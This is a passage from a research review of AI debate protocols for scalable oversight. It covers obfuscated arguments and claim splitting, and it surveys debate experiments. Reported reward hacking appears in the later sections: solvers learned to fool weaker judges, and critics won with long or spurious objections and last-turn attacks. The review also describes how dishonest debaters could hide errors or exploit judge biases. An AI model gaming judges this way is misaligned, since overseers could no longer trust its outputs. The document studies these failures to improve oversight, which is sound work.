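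This limit includes the leaves the opponent evaluates as well as those the judge checks. It is consistent with the fixed-procedure debates in which a person answers only one question, because the opponent in those debates has to work through the whole tree. The proof assumes that no two leaves contain the same question.

A protocol could avoid the limit if it used the structure of human judgment, as some proofs about computer programs use the program's code. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of a person's judgment, but they leave open weaker versions of the idea. They also ask whether a protocol could exploit the proposer's limited computing power, since the opponent can solve the same problems.

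### How the guarantees differ

Prover-estimator debate has an average-case guarantee, which limits the proposer's reward over a collection of questions, so a proposer that lies about one question in a thousand may lose very little. The protocol of Li and colleagues has a worst-case guarantee that the opponent has at least a ρ^(−d) chance of catching the lie on every false claim.

The protocols also differ in when honesty is the best strategy. Prover-estimator debate relies on a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the proposer commits to a strategy and the opponent then chooses its best response. For every dishonest proposer there is an opponent that defeats it, but different proposers may need different opponents. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the opponent several times for each update to the proposer, so that the proposer always learns from debates against an opponent that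 has adapted to it. If each completeness condition fails on at most 1% of questions, their proof implies that a proposer at equilibrium is wrong on fewer than 5%.

In the October protocol, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, the best one whatever the other debater does. An honest proposer with stable splits always wins, and an honest opponent follows the same sampling procedure against everyone. Li and colleagues say that training works much more reliably for this kind of equilibrium.

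| | Prover-estimator debate | Protocol of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Who picks the next subclaim** | The proposer, after seeing the opponent's probabilities | The opponent, at random with the dual weights |
| **Penalty for a fragile split** | The opponent can reduce the proposer's average reward | The proposer loses immediately |
| **Protection against false claims** | On average over many questions | On every question |
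| **When honesty is best** | When the opponent has adapted to the proposer | Always |
| **What the opponent must be able to do** | Match the proposer's knowledge and express doubt accurately | Calculate the sensitivity of the split |

The October protocol has the better guarantee on almost every point, but its training signal may still be weak. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a dishonest proposer can win up to 63 debates out of 64, while an honest one wins all 64. A model would need many debates on similar claims before this difference much affected what it learned.

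### True arguments that lose

Like prover-estimator debate, the October protocol can reject a true claim when the proposer knows only fragile arguments for it. For example, the split into five organ limits, which must all hold, has ρ = 5, so a proposer who uses it loses if the maximum ρ allowed is 4.

The proposer can sometimes avoid this by splitting more gradually. It could first divide the organs into two groups and then divide each group, so that no single split has a ρ above 3. Similarly, a limit of ρ = 4 allows repeated splits into four required subclaims, up to the debate's maximum depth. Five levels of such splits produce 1,024 required steps, and the opponent may have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a single error, which is no better than checking one step at random.

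In prover-estimator debate, the penalty for fragility is gradual. Suppose every split in a true argument has ten required subclaims, the tree has five levels, and the designers set ρ to 4. A dishonest opponent can spread its doubt as in the factoring example. The honest proposer then earns about 0.00001, while a proposer with stable splits is guaranteed at least 0.00024.

Both papers defend this penalty by arguing that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgments all being exactly right. That is reasonable for evidence from noisy experiments but less convincing for mathematics, where one false step ruins a proof but each step may be certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. Many true claims fall between mathematics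 and experimental evidence, such as the claim that a large program has no security holes. That claim may depend on thousands of parts being right, and nobody may be able to write a formal proof that they are.

### Does it solve the original problem?

Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement of prover-estimator debate. She praised the technical work but said it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims. She also called the paper's title, which describes the protocol as avoiding obfuscation, "a bit misleading." Irving replied that he agreed. The July 2026 version keeps the title, but its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

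Jacob Pfau, who wrote *Unexploitable search* with Irving, asked Barnes why the result hadn't changed her view. She answered that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. She had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, because a judge who ignores every suspicious argument also ignores honest ones that look the same.

I think Barnes is right about this. A dishonest proposer no longer gains anything from the factoring trick, which is progress. But an honest debater in the physics experiments, whose long argument had many required steps, would still have trouble winning. The protocol gives that debater a reason to look for a more stable argument but doesn't help it find one.

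Barnes thought that such arguments might exist more often than her experiments suggested, because the honest debaters could have made more use of independent lines of evidence. She also thought it might be hard to build obfuscated arguments for most claims. She also hoped for a protocol that could recognise when debaters know their subject well enough to find a flaw if there is one.

When another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked for a claim that might have no stable argument, Barnes replied that the old definition seemed to exclude any argument in which errors accumulate. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of up to ρ at each level, but the more they grow, the more resources the debate requires. Barnes added that stability and compactness trade off, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree gives evidence of which debater is dishonest.

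Irving pointed out that the proposer must also be able to answer its own subclaims. Without this requirement, a proposer could make almost any argument stable by encoding it so that one error affects many subclaims, but the resulting subclaims might be too hard for either debater to answer.

The commenter Gurkenglas asked what happens if the proposer knows where the flaw is and the opponent doesn't. Irving said the theory assumes two similar models, with the opponent able to see the proposer's reasoning or context. If the proposer is much stronger, the guarantee fails. The October protocol handles this objection better because its opponent picks subclaims without knowing which are false. It works even against a proposer with unlimited computing power, provided the judge can answer the leaves correctly.

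Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people make systematic mistakes, an objection neither protocol deals with. For example, judges might tend to believe claims that sound positive and reject claims that sound negative. The proposer, which writes the subclaims, could word them to exploit this bias. If the opponent predicts the judge's biased answers, its probabilities may contradict each other, and if it doesn't, it will be wrong when the judge decides. Irving replied that systematic mistakes can make the whole tree of human judgments unreliable even before debate takes a shortcut through it. He called this a big issue and said some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of systematic error.

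### A robust split can still be misleading

The October protocol also depends on the combining rule. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify that every split the rule accepts is valid, though the rule may reject valid splits that are hard to verify. The proof that the opponent can catch a wrong answer uses validity at its first step. If the split is invalid, the proposer's conclusion may be false even though every subclaim is true, so the opponent has no false subclaim to find.

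The fragility test doesn't detect this and may favour it. If only six of the twelve trials were favourable and the proposer pads the list with twelve trivial truths, 18 of 24 subclaims hold. Under a rule that simply counts answers, this gives ρ = 3, so the split is within a limit of 4, and every leaf the judge checks will be true.

Relevant subclaims can cause the same problem. Li and colleagues give the example of accepting a claim if most published papers support it. If journals in that field rarely publish unfavourable results, a proposer could report every paper correctly and still reach a false conclusion. Double counting is also hard to rule out. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge given just three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

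The designers could add the meta-question that Barnes and Christiano used, and require the proposer to defend the claim that its list supports the conclusion. If the conclusion requires both this claim and a majority of the twelve trials, eight of which are favourable, the meta-question gets a dual weight of 1 and ρ rises from 4 to 5. The opponent would then pick the meta-question in one round in five, and at depth 3 the guaranteed chance of catching a lie would fall from 1/64 to 1/125.

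## How finely should a claim be split?

A limit on ρ rules out fragile splits, but it still lets a proposer cut a claim into a few large subclaims or many small ones. Finer splitting makes each leaf shorter but creates more leaves to search, so the choice affects how likely one debate is to reach a hidden error and how much work the judge needs to check a leaf reliably.

### A proof of 4,096 steps

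Suppose a proposer defends a false claim with a proof of 4,096 steps, all of which must hold. One step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. None of the papers works through this example. Its figures, and any others below without a named source, are simple arithmetic on assumed numbers.

The proposer can split the proof down to single steps in several ways.

| Width q | Depth d | Leaves (q^d) | Subclaims the opponent chooses among | Chance that a random path ends at the error |
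|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 4,096 | 24 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 16 | 3 | 4,096 | 48 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 64 | 2 | 4,096 | 128 | 1 in 4,096 |

The width doesn't affect the chance of catching the error, because the number of leaves is always the same. It only changes the opponent's path to a leaf, from twelve choices between two subclaims to two choices among 64.

If splitting stops earlier, with 64 steps in each leaf, there are only 64 leaves, and a random path has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching the error. But the judge has to read 64 times as much in each debate. Reaching the error takes 64 debates on average, so the judge reads 4,096 steps in total, as many as with one-step leaves. Coarse leaves still help in training, because a proposer who loses one false debate in 64 has a clearer reason to stop lying than one who loses one in 4,096.

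This equality assumes that the judge always recognises the error when reading it. If the judge spots it with probability *h*, the average amount of reading becomes 4,096/*h* steps. Leaf size then matters only through its effect on *h*.

| Judge | Spots the error in a 1-step leaf | Spots it in a 64-step leaf | Average reading, 1-step leaves | Average reading, 64-step leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
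| Equally good at both | 95% | 95% | 4,312 | 4,312 |
| Loses track in long passages | 95% | 50% | 4,312 | 8,192 |
| Misunderstands isolated steps | 60% | 90% | 6,827 | 4,551 |

Fine leaves win with the second judge and coarse leaves with the third.

Coarse leaves have a further advantage if the judge needs background before reading each leaf. If the necessary definitions are as long as 20 steps, a judge who never misses the error reads an average of 86,016 steps with single-step leaves and 5,376 with 64-step leaves. If each step in a leaf also multiplies the judge's chance of spotting the error by 0.99, the best leaf size is about 36 steps.

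The judge can also reject a sound leaf by mistake. Suppose the judge rejects 1% of sound single-step leaves and spots 95% of real errors. A correct proof then loses 1% of debates and the false one loses 1.02%, so the two are almost impossible to tell apart. Now suppose the judge does worse with 64-step leaves, rejecting 5% of sound ones and spotting only 80% of errors. The correct proof then loses 5% of debates and the false one loses 6.2%. This gap is about 50 times larger, and the judge can tell the two proofs apart with roughly an eighth of the reading.

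### How sure the judge has to be about a leaf

Barnes and Christiano's honest physics trees had around 30 nodes, with fewer than half expanded. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a leaf. Where the debaters disagreed most, one was about 100% confident and the other about 96%.

Such small disagreements can decide the whole argument. If 30 independent leaves must all hold and each is 96% likely to be true, the argument has a 29% chance of being right. The debater who gives every leaf 100% accepts the conclusion and the one who gives every leaf 96% rejects it, though they nearly agree about each leaf.

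Splitting further shrinks the disagreement at each leaf. An opponent who gives the 4,096-step proof the same 29% chance of being right, and spreads its doubt evenly, would give each leaf a 98.1% chance if there were 64 leaves and a 99.97% chance if there were 4,096. A judge who can barely tell 96% from 100% cannot tell 99.97% from 100%, even though a single step is much easier to read.

### Wide trees and deep trees

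The proof is hard to check because a single error ruins it. A robust argument can take far fewer debates to check, even if it has more leaves. Suppose every split has 99 subclaims with two-thirds support, which keeps ρ within 4. A tree of depth 2 then has 9,801 leaves, but under the sampling rule of Li and colleagues, each debate has at least a 1 in 16 chance of catching a wrong answer. At that rate, 47 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. Random paths through the 4,096-step proof would take about 12,270 debates to give the same chance.

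In this protocol, adding a third level of depth raises the number of debates to 191, while wider splits need no more debates as long as ρ stays within 4.

In prover-estimator debate, the bound on compute grows exponentially with q, the number of subclaims a claim is split into. The bound includes a factor of q · 2^(3q), which is about 84 million times as large for ten subclaims as for two, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that q stays constant as questions get longer.

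A proposer can't always avoid the large factor of a wide split by using several narrow ones instead. Suppose a claim needs a majority of nine trials to be favourable. The proposer could divide the trials into three groups of three, take the majority in each group, and then take the majority of the groups. The factor is only 1,536 for three subclaims. But if two trials are favourable in each of two groups and none in the third, the claim passes with only four favourable trials out of nine, so the narrower tree is invalid.

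### What happens when software splits more finely

Automatic fact-checking offers more direct evidence, because researchers can split the same text more or less finely and see how often the verdict is right. The clearest experiment in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) used 3,000 texts, each made by combining one to nine labelled sentences from Bing Chat's answers. A language model split each text into a set number of subclaims, from two to nine, and a checker judged each subclaim against search results.

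| Length of text | F1 unsplit | Best F1 | Subclaims at the best F1 | F1 with nine subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1 (unsplit) | 0.85 |
| 5 sentences | 0.75 | 0.86 | 3 or 4 | 0.79 |
| 9 sentences | 0.62 | 0.73 | 6 | 0.62 |

Splitting helped with long texts up to a point, after which it did harm. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let A(*k*) be the checker's accuracy on a claim of complexity *k*. Splitting lowers the complexity from *k*ₒ to *k*_d, but it raises the error rate from *e*, for one search, to E, which covers mistakes in the split and in all the extra searches. It helps when

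A(*k*_d) × (1 − E) > A(*k*ₒ) × (1 − *e*).

Suppose *e* is 5%. A weak checker that correctly judges 70% of whole claims and 90% of simple ones gains from splitting if E is below about 26%. A strong checker that correctly judges 88% of whole claims and 92% of simple ones gains only if E is below about 9%. Hu and colleagues did not measure *e* or E, so we can use the formula to explain their results but not to predict other results.

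Their comparison of checkers fits the explanation, though. On 382 claims from Wikipedia, splitting each claim into an average of 3.9 parts raised the balanced accuracy (50% for guessing) of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger checker, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%. *MiniCheck* (2024) had already reported that dividing claims into two to four facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance, at two to four times the cost.

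Some of the harm comes from bad splits rather than from splitting finely. In one set of longer answers, splitting lowered GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%. When a model looked for mistakes in the splits and revised them, balanced accuracy rose to 67.0%. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), dividing numerical claims into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions led the checker to side issues.

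The rule for combining scores may also contribute. Hu and colleagues score a text by the harmonic mean of its subclaims' scores, an average that gives extra weight to low values, and accept the text if the result is above 0.5. Suppose one subclaim is false and scores 0.2, while the others each score 0.95. The text scores 0.49 and fails if it has four subclaims, but scores 0.54 and passes if it has five. Finer splitting can therefore let a text with an error pass under this rule, even if the checker judges every subclaim well.

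How finely a claim should be split also depends on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* compares claims containing one to sixteen facts, and fragments too trivial to count as facts, such as "String exists" for a book called *The String*. With retrieved evidence, one checker's confidence was highest on claims with a single fact, and another's was highest on claims with four. On claims of two or four facts, the paper's learned splitting system raised the checker's confidence by 0.07 on average. Accuracy rose by 0.12, but that figure covers only claims from one of the two sources.

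### Checking proofs and reasoning in pieces

Proofs are closer to the 4,096-step example, because one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a language model check a whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejected the proof as soon as any check found an error. They stopped splitting once the segments reached a minimum size.

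Checking proofs passage by passage raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1, which combines its accuracy on correct and incorrect proofs, from 0.780 to 0.849 on 300 solutions to olympiad problems. The model caught more of the incorrect proofs (about 84%, up from 68%) but accepted fewer of the correct ones (86%, down from 92%). Smaller pieces don't account for all of the gain, because the method also checks each passage up to three times. But Huang and colleagues found that reading the proof only once, in small enough chunks, also improved performance.

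They then inspected 20 proofs that were labeled correct in the dataset but rejected by GPT-5-mini. Ten had a serious error that the human graders had missed, six had a minor one, and only four rejections made no sense. For a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 rejections made no sense. So closer reading can make a strong judge more accurate but make a weak one more likely to report errors that aren't there. This matters because debate is meant for judges who are weaker than the debaters.

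A small piece is easier to judge if it includes what it depends on. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as separate modules, each stating its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The checker also sees the statements of any earlier results the module uses. In one olympiad proof, Lemma 4.2 states that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. The proof of Lemma 5.1 then uses it as if it showed that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The checker catches the mistake because it can compare this use with what Lemma 4.2 states, which a judge who saw only the sentence citing the lemma could not do.

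On competition problems, checking a proof module by module and checking it as a whole both found around 90% of the errors, but checking by module produced fewer false alarms. Research papers are longer and harder, and on 100 of them with 109 known errors in total, checking by module found considerably more errors than checking the whole proof.

Studies of *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution instead of only its answer, give mixed results on step size. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used such models to choose among partial solutions to mathematics problems, checking after every one to four steps. For a strong solver with a small checker, checking every third step gave a peak accuracy about 4% higher than checking every step. Checking every third step reached about 88% accuracy with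 a quarter of the computation that checking every step needed for 87.5%. A weaker solver did best on the same problems with a check at every step. These results measure how well checks guide a search, and fewer checks leave more computation for exploring other solutions. The gains from checking less often therefore don't show that the checker judges longer passages better.

*ToolPRM* (2025) found that finer-grained reward models were more accurate, both at single steps and over whole sequences. They judged function calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software, which divide naturally into parts. Ordinary reasoning has no such boundaries. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that most systems split it at line breaks or similar marks, and that valid reasoning can score badly because a split falls in an awkward place.

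### What changes when the splitter wants to win

In all these studies, neutral software split the claims. A dishonest proposer would look for the granularity at which the judge is least accurate. It could stop splitting early if the judge gets lost in long passages, or keep splitting if the judge misreads isolated statements. Average accuracy at a given size may therefore overstate how accurate the judge would be in a debate.

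Fact-checking systems usually check every subclaim, so their mistakes add up as the number of subclaims grows. A debate judge checks only one, which avoids this problem if the subclaim is chosen at random, but a dishonest opponent can choose one that the judge will get wrong. Suppose a correct proof has 4,096 steps, split into 64 leaves of 64 steps each, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each leaf. The chance that the judge would wrongly reject at least one leaf is 47%. If the proof is instead split into single steps and the error rate falls to 0.1%, that chance rises to 98%. An opponent who can predict the judge's mistakes will steer the debate to one of them, so finer splitting can hurt an honest proposer even when it makes the judge ten times more reliable on each leaf.

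Debate has one advantage over these systems: the debaters can explain a leaf. If a sentence is misleading on its own, the honest debater can quote what came before it. This should reduce the harm from lost context, though the judge then has more to read and may have to decide which explanation is right.

In these studies, very coarse and very fine splits both caused errors, and the best size depended on the judge. I think that pattern probably carries over to debate, but the numbers don't, because most of the checkers were small models even by the standards of the time, and none of the studies tested human judges.

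### Who decides when to stop?

A dishonest proposer gains by ending the decomposition early if a large leaf contains an error that the judge will overlook. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports in its error analysis that, even without an adversary, automatic checkers often accepted unsplit claims when the evidence supported only some of their parts. A proposer could exploit this by leaving one false detail in a leaf full of well-documented facts.

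Splitting a claim too finely can help a dishonest debater on either side. Hu and colleagues give the example of a text about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, whose success "will depend on a variety of factors". One method turned part of this into the subclaim "One factor is its performance in combat situations." Without the rest of the text, a judge can't tell what the factor affects or which aircraft the sentence describes. A dishonest opponent could push an honest proposer towards subclaims like this one, and a dishonest proposer could use them to hide what its claim originally meant.

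The judge is a poor choice to decide when to stop splitting a claim, because it can be confident and still be wrong. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* describes a system that learns to split claims, with a reward that depends on the checker's confidence. For claims of four facts taken from ChatGPT's texts, with retrieved evidence, the system raised confidence from 0.62 to 0.64 compared with a standard splitting method, but accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.65. A proposer who learned to stop when the judge was most confident could deliberately cause a similar drop in accuracy.

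With a fixed depth, as in the protocol of Li and colleagues, no one in the debate decides when to stop splitting, but the leaves can still vary in size. With width 16 and depth 3, a proposer could put single steps of the 4,096-step proof into 15 of the subclaims and the remaining 4,081 steps into the last. If the proposer repeats this uneven split at each level and the opponent always picks the large subclaim, the judge receives a leaf of 4,051 steps. The protocol's guarantee assumes that the judge answers that leaf correctly.

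The rules could instead require equal parts, as Huang and colleagues do by halving a proof, but outside mathematics and code, a claim's length rarely measures how hard it is to judge. *VeriTrail* (2025), which finds unsupported statements in AI-written text, keeps trying to split each claim until the model returns only one subclaim, with a limit of 20 attempts. This avoids endless splitting, but a sentence that can't be split further may still be too hard for the judge or too short to understand.

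If the debaters decide whether to continue and lose points for each further round, as Barnes and Christiano propose, the right penalty depends on how finely the claim is split. Suppose exposing the error in the 4,096-step proof is worth one point, and each round splits the remaining steps in half. An honest opponent who is guessing reaches the right 64-step leaf one time in 64, after six rounds, and so breaks even at a penalty of 0.0026 points per round. Reaching the right single step takes twelve rounds and succeeds one time in 4,096, so the break-even penalty falls to 0.00002. A penalty that small would hardly deter a dishonest debater from prolonging the debate.

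The designers could also choose a leaf size before the debate by testing the judge on leaves of several sizes with known answers, including some that a debater wrote to mislead. They would need to record how often the judge misses errors and how often it rejects sound leaves. Either debater could then demand another split of any leaf above the chosen size, and every leaf would have to state the definitions and earlier results it relies on. This prevents a proposer from stopping early and an opponent from dragging out the debate, but the designers would have to repeat the tests for each new kind of judge or subject.

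## What have debate experiments shown about the choice of split?

Debate experiments have shown little about who should choose the split, because most of them don't split claims. Typically, two people or two AI models argue about a whole answer for a few turns, and then a judge picks a side. Nobody offers a list of subclaims with a rule for combining them, and the debate never moves from a claim to its subclaims. Such an experiment can show whether debate helps a judge, but not whether a proposer gains by choosing the split. The physics debates of 2020 did move from claims to subclaims, but they produced examples rather than measurements.

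In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe their study as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. Their debates split claims repeatedly, but neither debater learned to play well.

### A test of prover-estimator debate

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that one option was correct. As the protocol requires, the proposer chose both the split and the path through it, while the opponent only estimated probabilities. When the debate reached a claim that counted as simple, a stronger model (GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0) judged it several times, and the majority answer decided the result.

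Both debaters began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model that is very small by current standards, with about a billion parameters. Guan and Hou then trained the copies separately, using the *Brier score* for the opponent. This is the squared difference between the opponent's probability and the truth, counted as 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. An opponent that gives a subclaim a 90% chance of being true scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. An opponent that always says 50% scores 0.25.

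Training rewarded the proposer for finding subclaims that the opponent had misjudged and for splits that led to the right final answer, and penalized it for moving too far from the original model. Guan and Hou updated the opponent in every round of training and the proposer in every fifth round, for up to 100 rounds.

Training changed very little. The opponent's accuracy stayed around 60%. Its Brier score avoided some of the worst values early on but kept fluctuating and never improved steadily. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs stayed close to those of the original model. Guan and Hou say that an untrained proposer would probably have behaved much the same. When they tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the opponent's scores still fluctuated and the proposer's reward stayed near zero. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

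In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the splits were bad. One subclaim didn't represent the answer it was supposed to support, and the next subclaim down wasn't directly related to the first. The opponent had the whole passage but gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between incentives and optimisation, in which training by small adjustments may never find the strategies that the rewards favour. In their account, the problems made each other worse. Incoherent subclaims made the judge's answers unreliable, the opponent learned poorly from those answers, and the proposer then got no clear signal about what to improve.

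The paper calls the failure structural rather than merely a matter of scale. I don't think the experiment can show this, because the paper's listed limitations include small models, little computing power, shallow trees and no direct training on the quality of splits. If the proposer learned only in every fifth round, 100 rounds gave it about 20 updates, so it may have barely started to learn. The abstract says that the debaters came to exploit the opponent's weaknesses, but a proposer that hardly changed can't have learned much about how to do that.

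### Did the test meet the theory's conditions?

The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantees an honest proposer a reward only if the debaters can correctly answer nearly every subclaim in the tree. Guan and Hou's opponent was right roughly 60% of the time, and the proposer started from the same model, so it probably did little better. A tree with two levels and three subclaims under each claim has 12 subclaims. If a debater gets each one right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 0.2% chance of getting them all right.

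The splits also had to be valid and stable, but a split is neither if its subclaims drift away from the claim above them. Li and colleagues make a proposer lose immediately if its split is invalid. Guan and Hou describe no such rule, so an invalid split could affect their proposer only through noisy rewards later on.

The opponent's training also differed from the theory. Guan and Hou scored each probability separately instead of penalising the opponent for contradicting its earlier estimates. This training therefore did not reward the opponent for learning beliefs such as "exactly one of these ten intervals contains a factor", which it would need to counter the factoring trick.

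Guan and Hou followed the recommendation to update the opponent several times for each update to the proposer. But the theorem assumes that the opponent becomes a good match for the proposer, and theirs did not. These failures therefore don't contradict the theorem, and Guan and Hou say their results shouldn't count as a refutation of the protocol.

The proposer's low rewards are also hard to interpret, because the theorem guarantees even an honest proposer only a small reward. Guan and Hou don't report rewards for true and false claims separately, so their averages can't show whether the rewards favoured honesty.

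The experiment also didn't test obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou didn't build a set of claims with hidden flaws or measure whether the proposer hid errors. They assumed that anyone with basic reading skills could answer the original questions, so the judge could have answered them without a split. Their results suggest that small models trained briefly don't produce usable splits. A capable proposer might produce much better splits, or might hide errors much more effectively.

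### Human debates about short stories

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) also used QuALITY, but with human debaters and without a tree. They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 students from its debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge hadn't read the story. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine.

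The debaters chose their own arguments, and the judge could question them between rounds. The judge decided when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round. This gave judges some control over the discussion, but nobody had to break an answer into subclaims.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for an answer assigned at random. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a significant difference.

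Obfuscated arguments don't seem to have been a significant problem. Michael and colleagues examined the debates that ended in wrong verdicts and labelled only 4% of them as hard for even an attentive judge to follow. Judging by their percentages, this was one debate out of about 24. The honest debater failed to use important evidence in 46% of the wrongly judged debates, and the judge missed a clear argument in 38%.

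The stories probably explain much of this. They average about 28,000 characters, or roughly 110 passages of the maximum quotable length. An honest debater can search that many passages and show the judge the one that exposes a lie, but could not search all the possible factors of a 600-digit number. A quotation can also settle a point by itself, while an objection to one step of a physics argument may need another long argument to support it. The debates also averaged fewer than three rounds, which gave a dishonest debater little time to build a long chain of steps.

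Michael and colleagues warn that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have worked, and that on some questions both debaters' best arguments might be too complex for the judge. The high accuracy they report is therefore good evidence that debate works when both debaters can search the text they are debating, but weak evidence that it works when the debate depends on long reasoning.

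The consultancies provide a little evidence about letting the judge choose the questions. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. But consultancies also lack an opponent to point out what the consultant is hiding, so these results can't isolate the effect of relying on the judge's questions.

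*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned answers in three turns each, of at most 100 words, with no subclaims. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but consultancy did not improve their accuracy.

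In one version of an experiment by Carro and colleagues, people read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% afterwards. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carries over between claims, but by their own test the difference is well within what chance would produce. Splitting depends on a similar inference, because the judge checks one leaf and draws a conclusion about the rest of the tree.

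### Critics who choose what to attack

In several experiments from 2026, one model writes a complete solution, another criticises it, and a weaker model judges the result. The critic chooses which error to raise, much as an opponent chooses a subclaim. But the models debate the solution as a whole rather than splitting it into subclaims.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports using this format at Google DeepMind to train a solver on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the weaker model, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

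The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early tests without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. One of their prompts told the critic that if it couldn't find an error, it should point the judge to the part of the solution that most needed attention, which is similar to the task of an opponent facing an obfuscated argument. But after training, this critic behaved like one told to be honest, and both sometimes quibbled about the wording of the problem.

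In a summary with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes. They also worry that limiting the critique's length may prevent the critic from explaining real flaws. Splitting the solution might ease this tradeoff, since an opponent can challenge a subclaim just by naming it. But the debaters would still have to argue about the last subclaim, and the critic could try the same tricks there.

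The judge's task also differed from the task in a debate that uses splits. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether every step was. Even if the critic found a real flaw, the judge might still have to work out the answer itself, because a flawed solution can end with the right number. That extra work removes part of the advantage of checking one small step.

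Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing granularity, though their experiment had no critic. They had the solver write numbered steps, each under a character limit, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. They suspect that following the format distracted the model from the maths. The solver still decided what each step said, and the judge read the whole solution, so the result doesn't show how well an opponent could use such steps.

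Kenton and colleagues describe another training experiment, on easier maths problems, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win over the judge with spurious objections. In one version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The order of turns could matter in the same way if a protocol lets the opponent pick a subclaim, because an objection does more damage when the proposer can't answer it.

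Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied how extra rounds affect a judge that debaters are trying to exploit. It generated many solutions to each problem and favoured those that the judge scored highest, instead of training a model. On programming problems, choosing the best of up to 20 solutions this way lowered accuracy because the judge preferred some convincing wrong ones. Adding a critique prevented this drop, and adding a reply to the critique raised accuracy further. The reply also helped on visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs in Lean.

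Each round of debate in Arcadia adds another comment on the same solution, so the debates it calls "deeper" have more rounds but don't go further down a decomposition tree. Extending the method to real trees would be expensive. Each question already required about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500, and another round with 20 alternatives at each point would multiply both by about 20. Arcadia suggests future work on protocols that encourage recursive splitting.

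In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), replies made no measurable difference. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution, and the judge could see the whole problem. Debate helped three of the five pairs of models tested on code and logic, mostly by leading judges to reject wrong solutions. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

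A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds maths problems and gives the scores for each format. When Gemini 3.1 Pro debated logic puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash judged, the judge scored 0.906 after a full debate, 0.896 after a single critique, and 0.766 when the solver argued alone. These are *macro-F1* scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1 and give right and wrong solutions equal weight. A commenter objected that a critic who can agree with the solver is more like an assistant to the grader than an opponent in a debate.

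For code, the critic could give the judge an input on which the program fails. One such objection can be enough, which fits the idea that an opponent who has found the error only has to point to it. This doesn't show what happens when the opponent knows that a solution is wrong but can't find the error.

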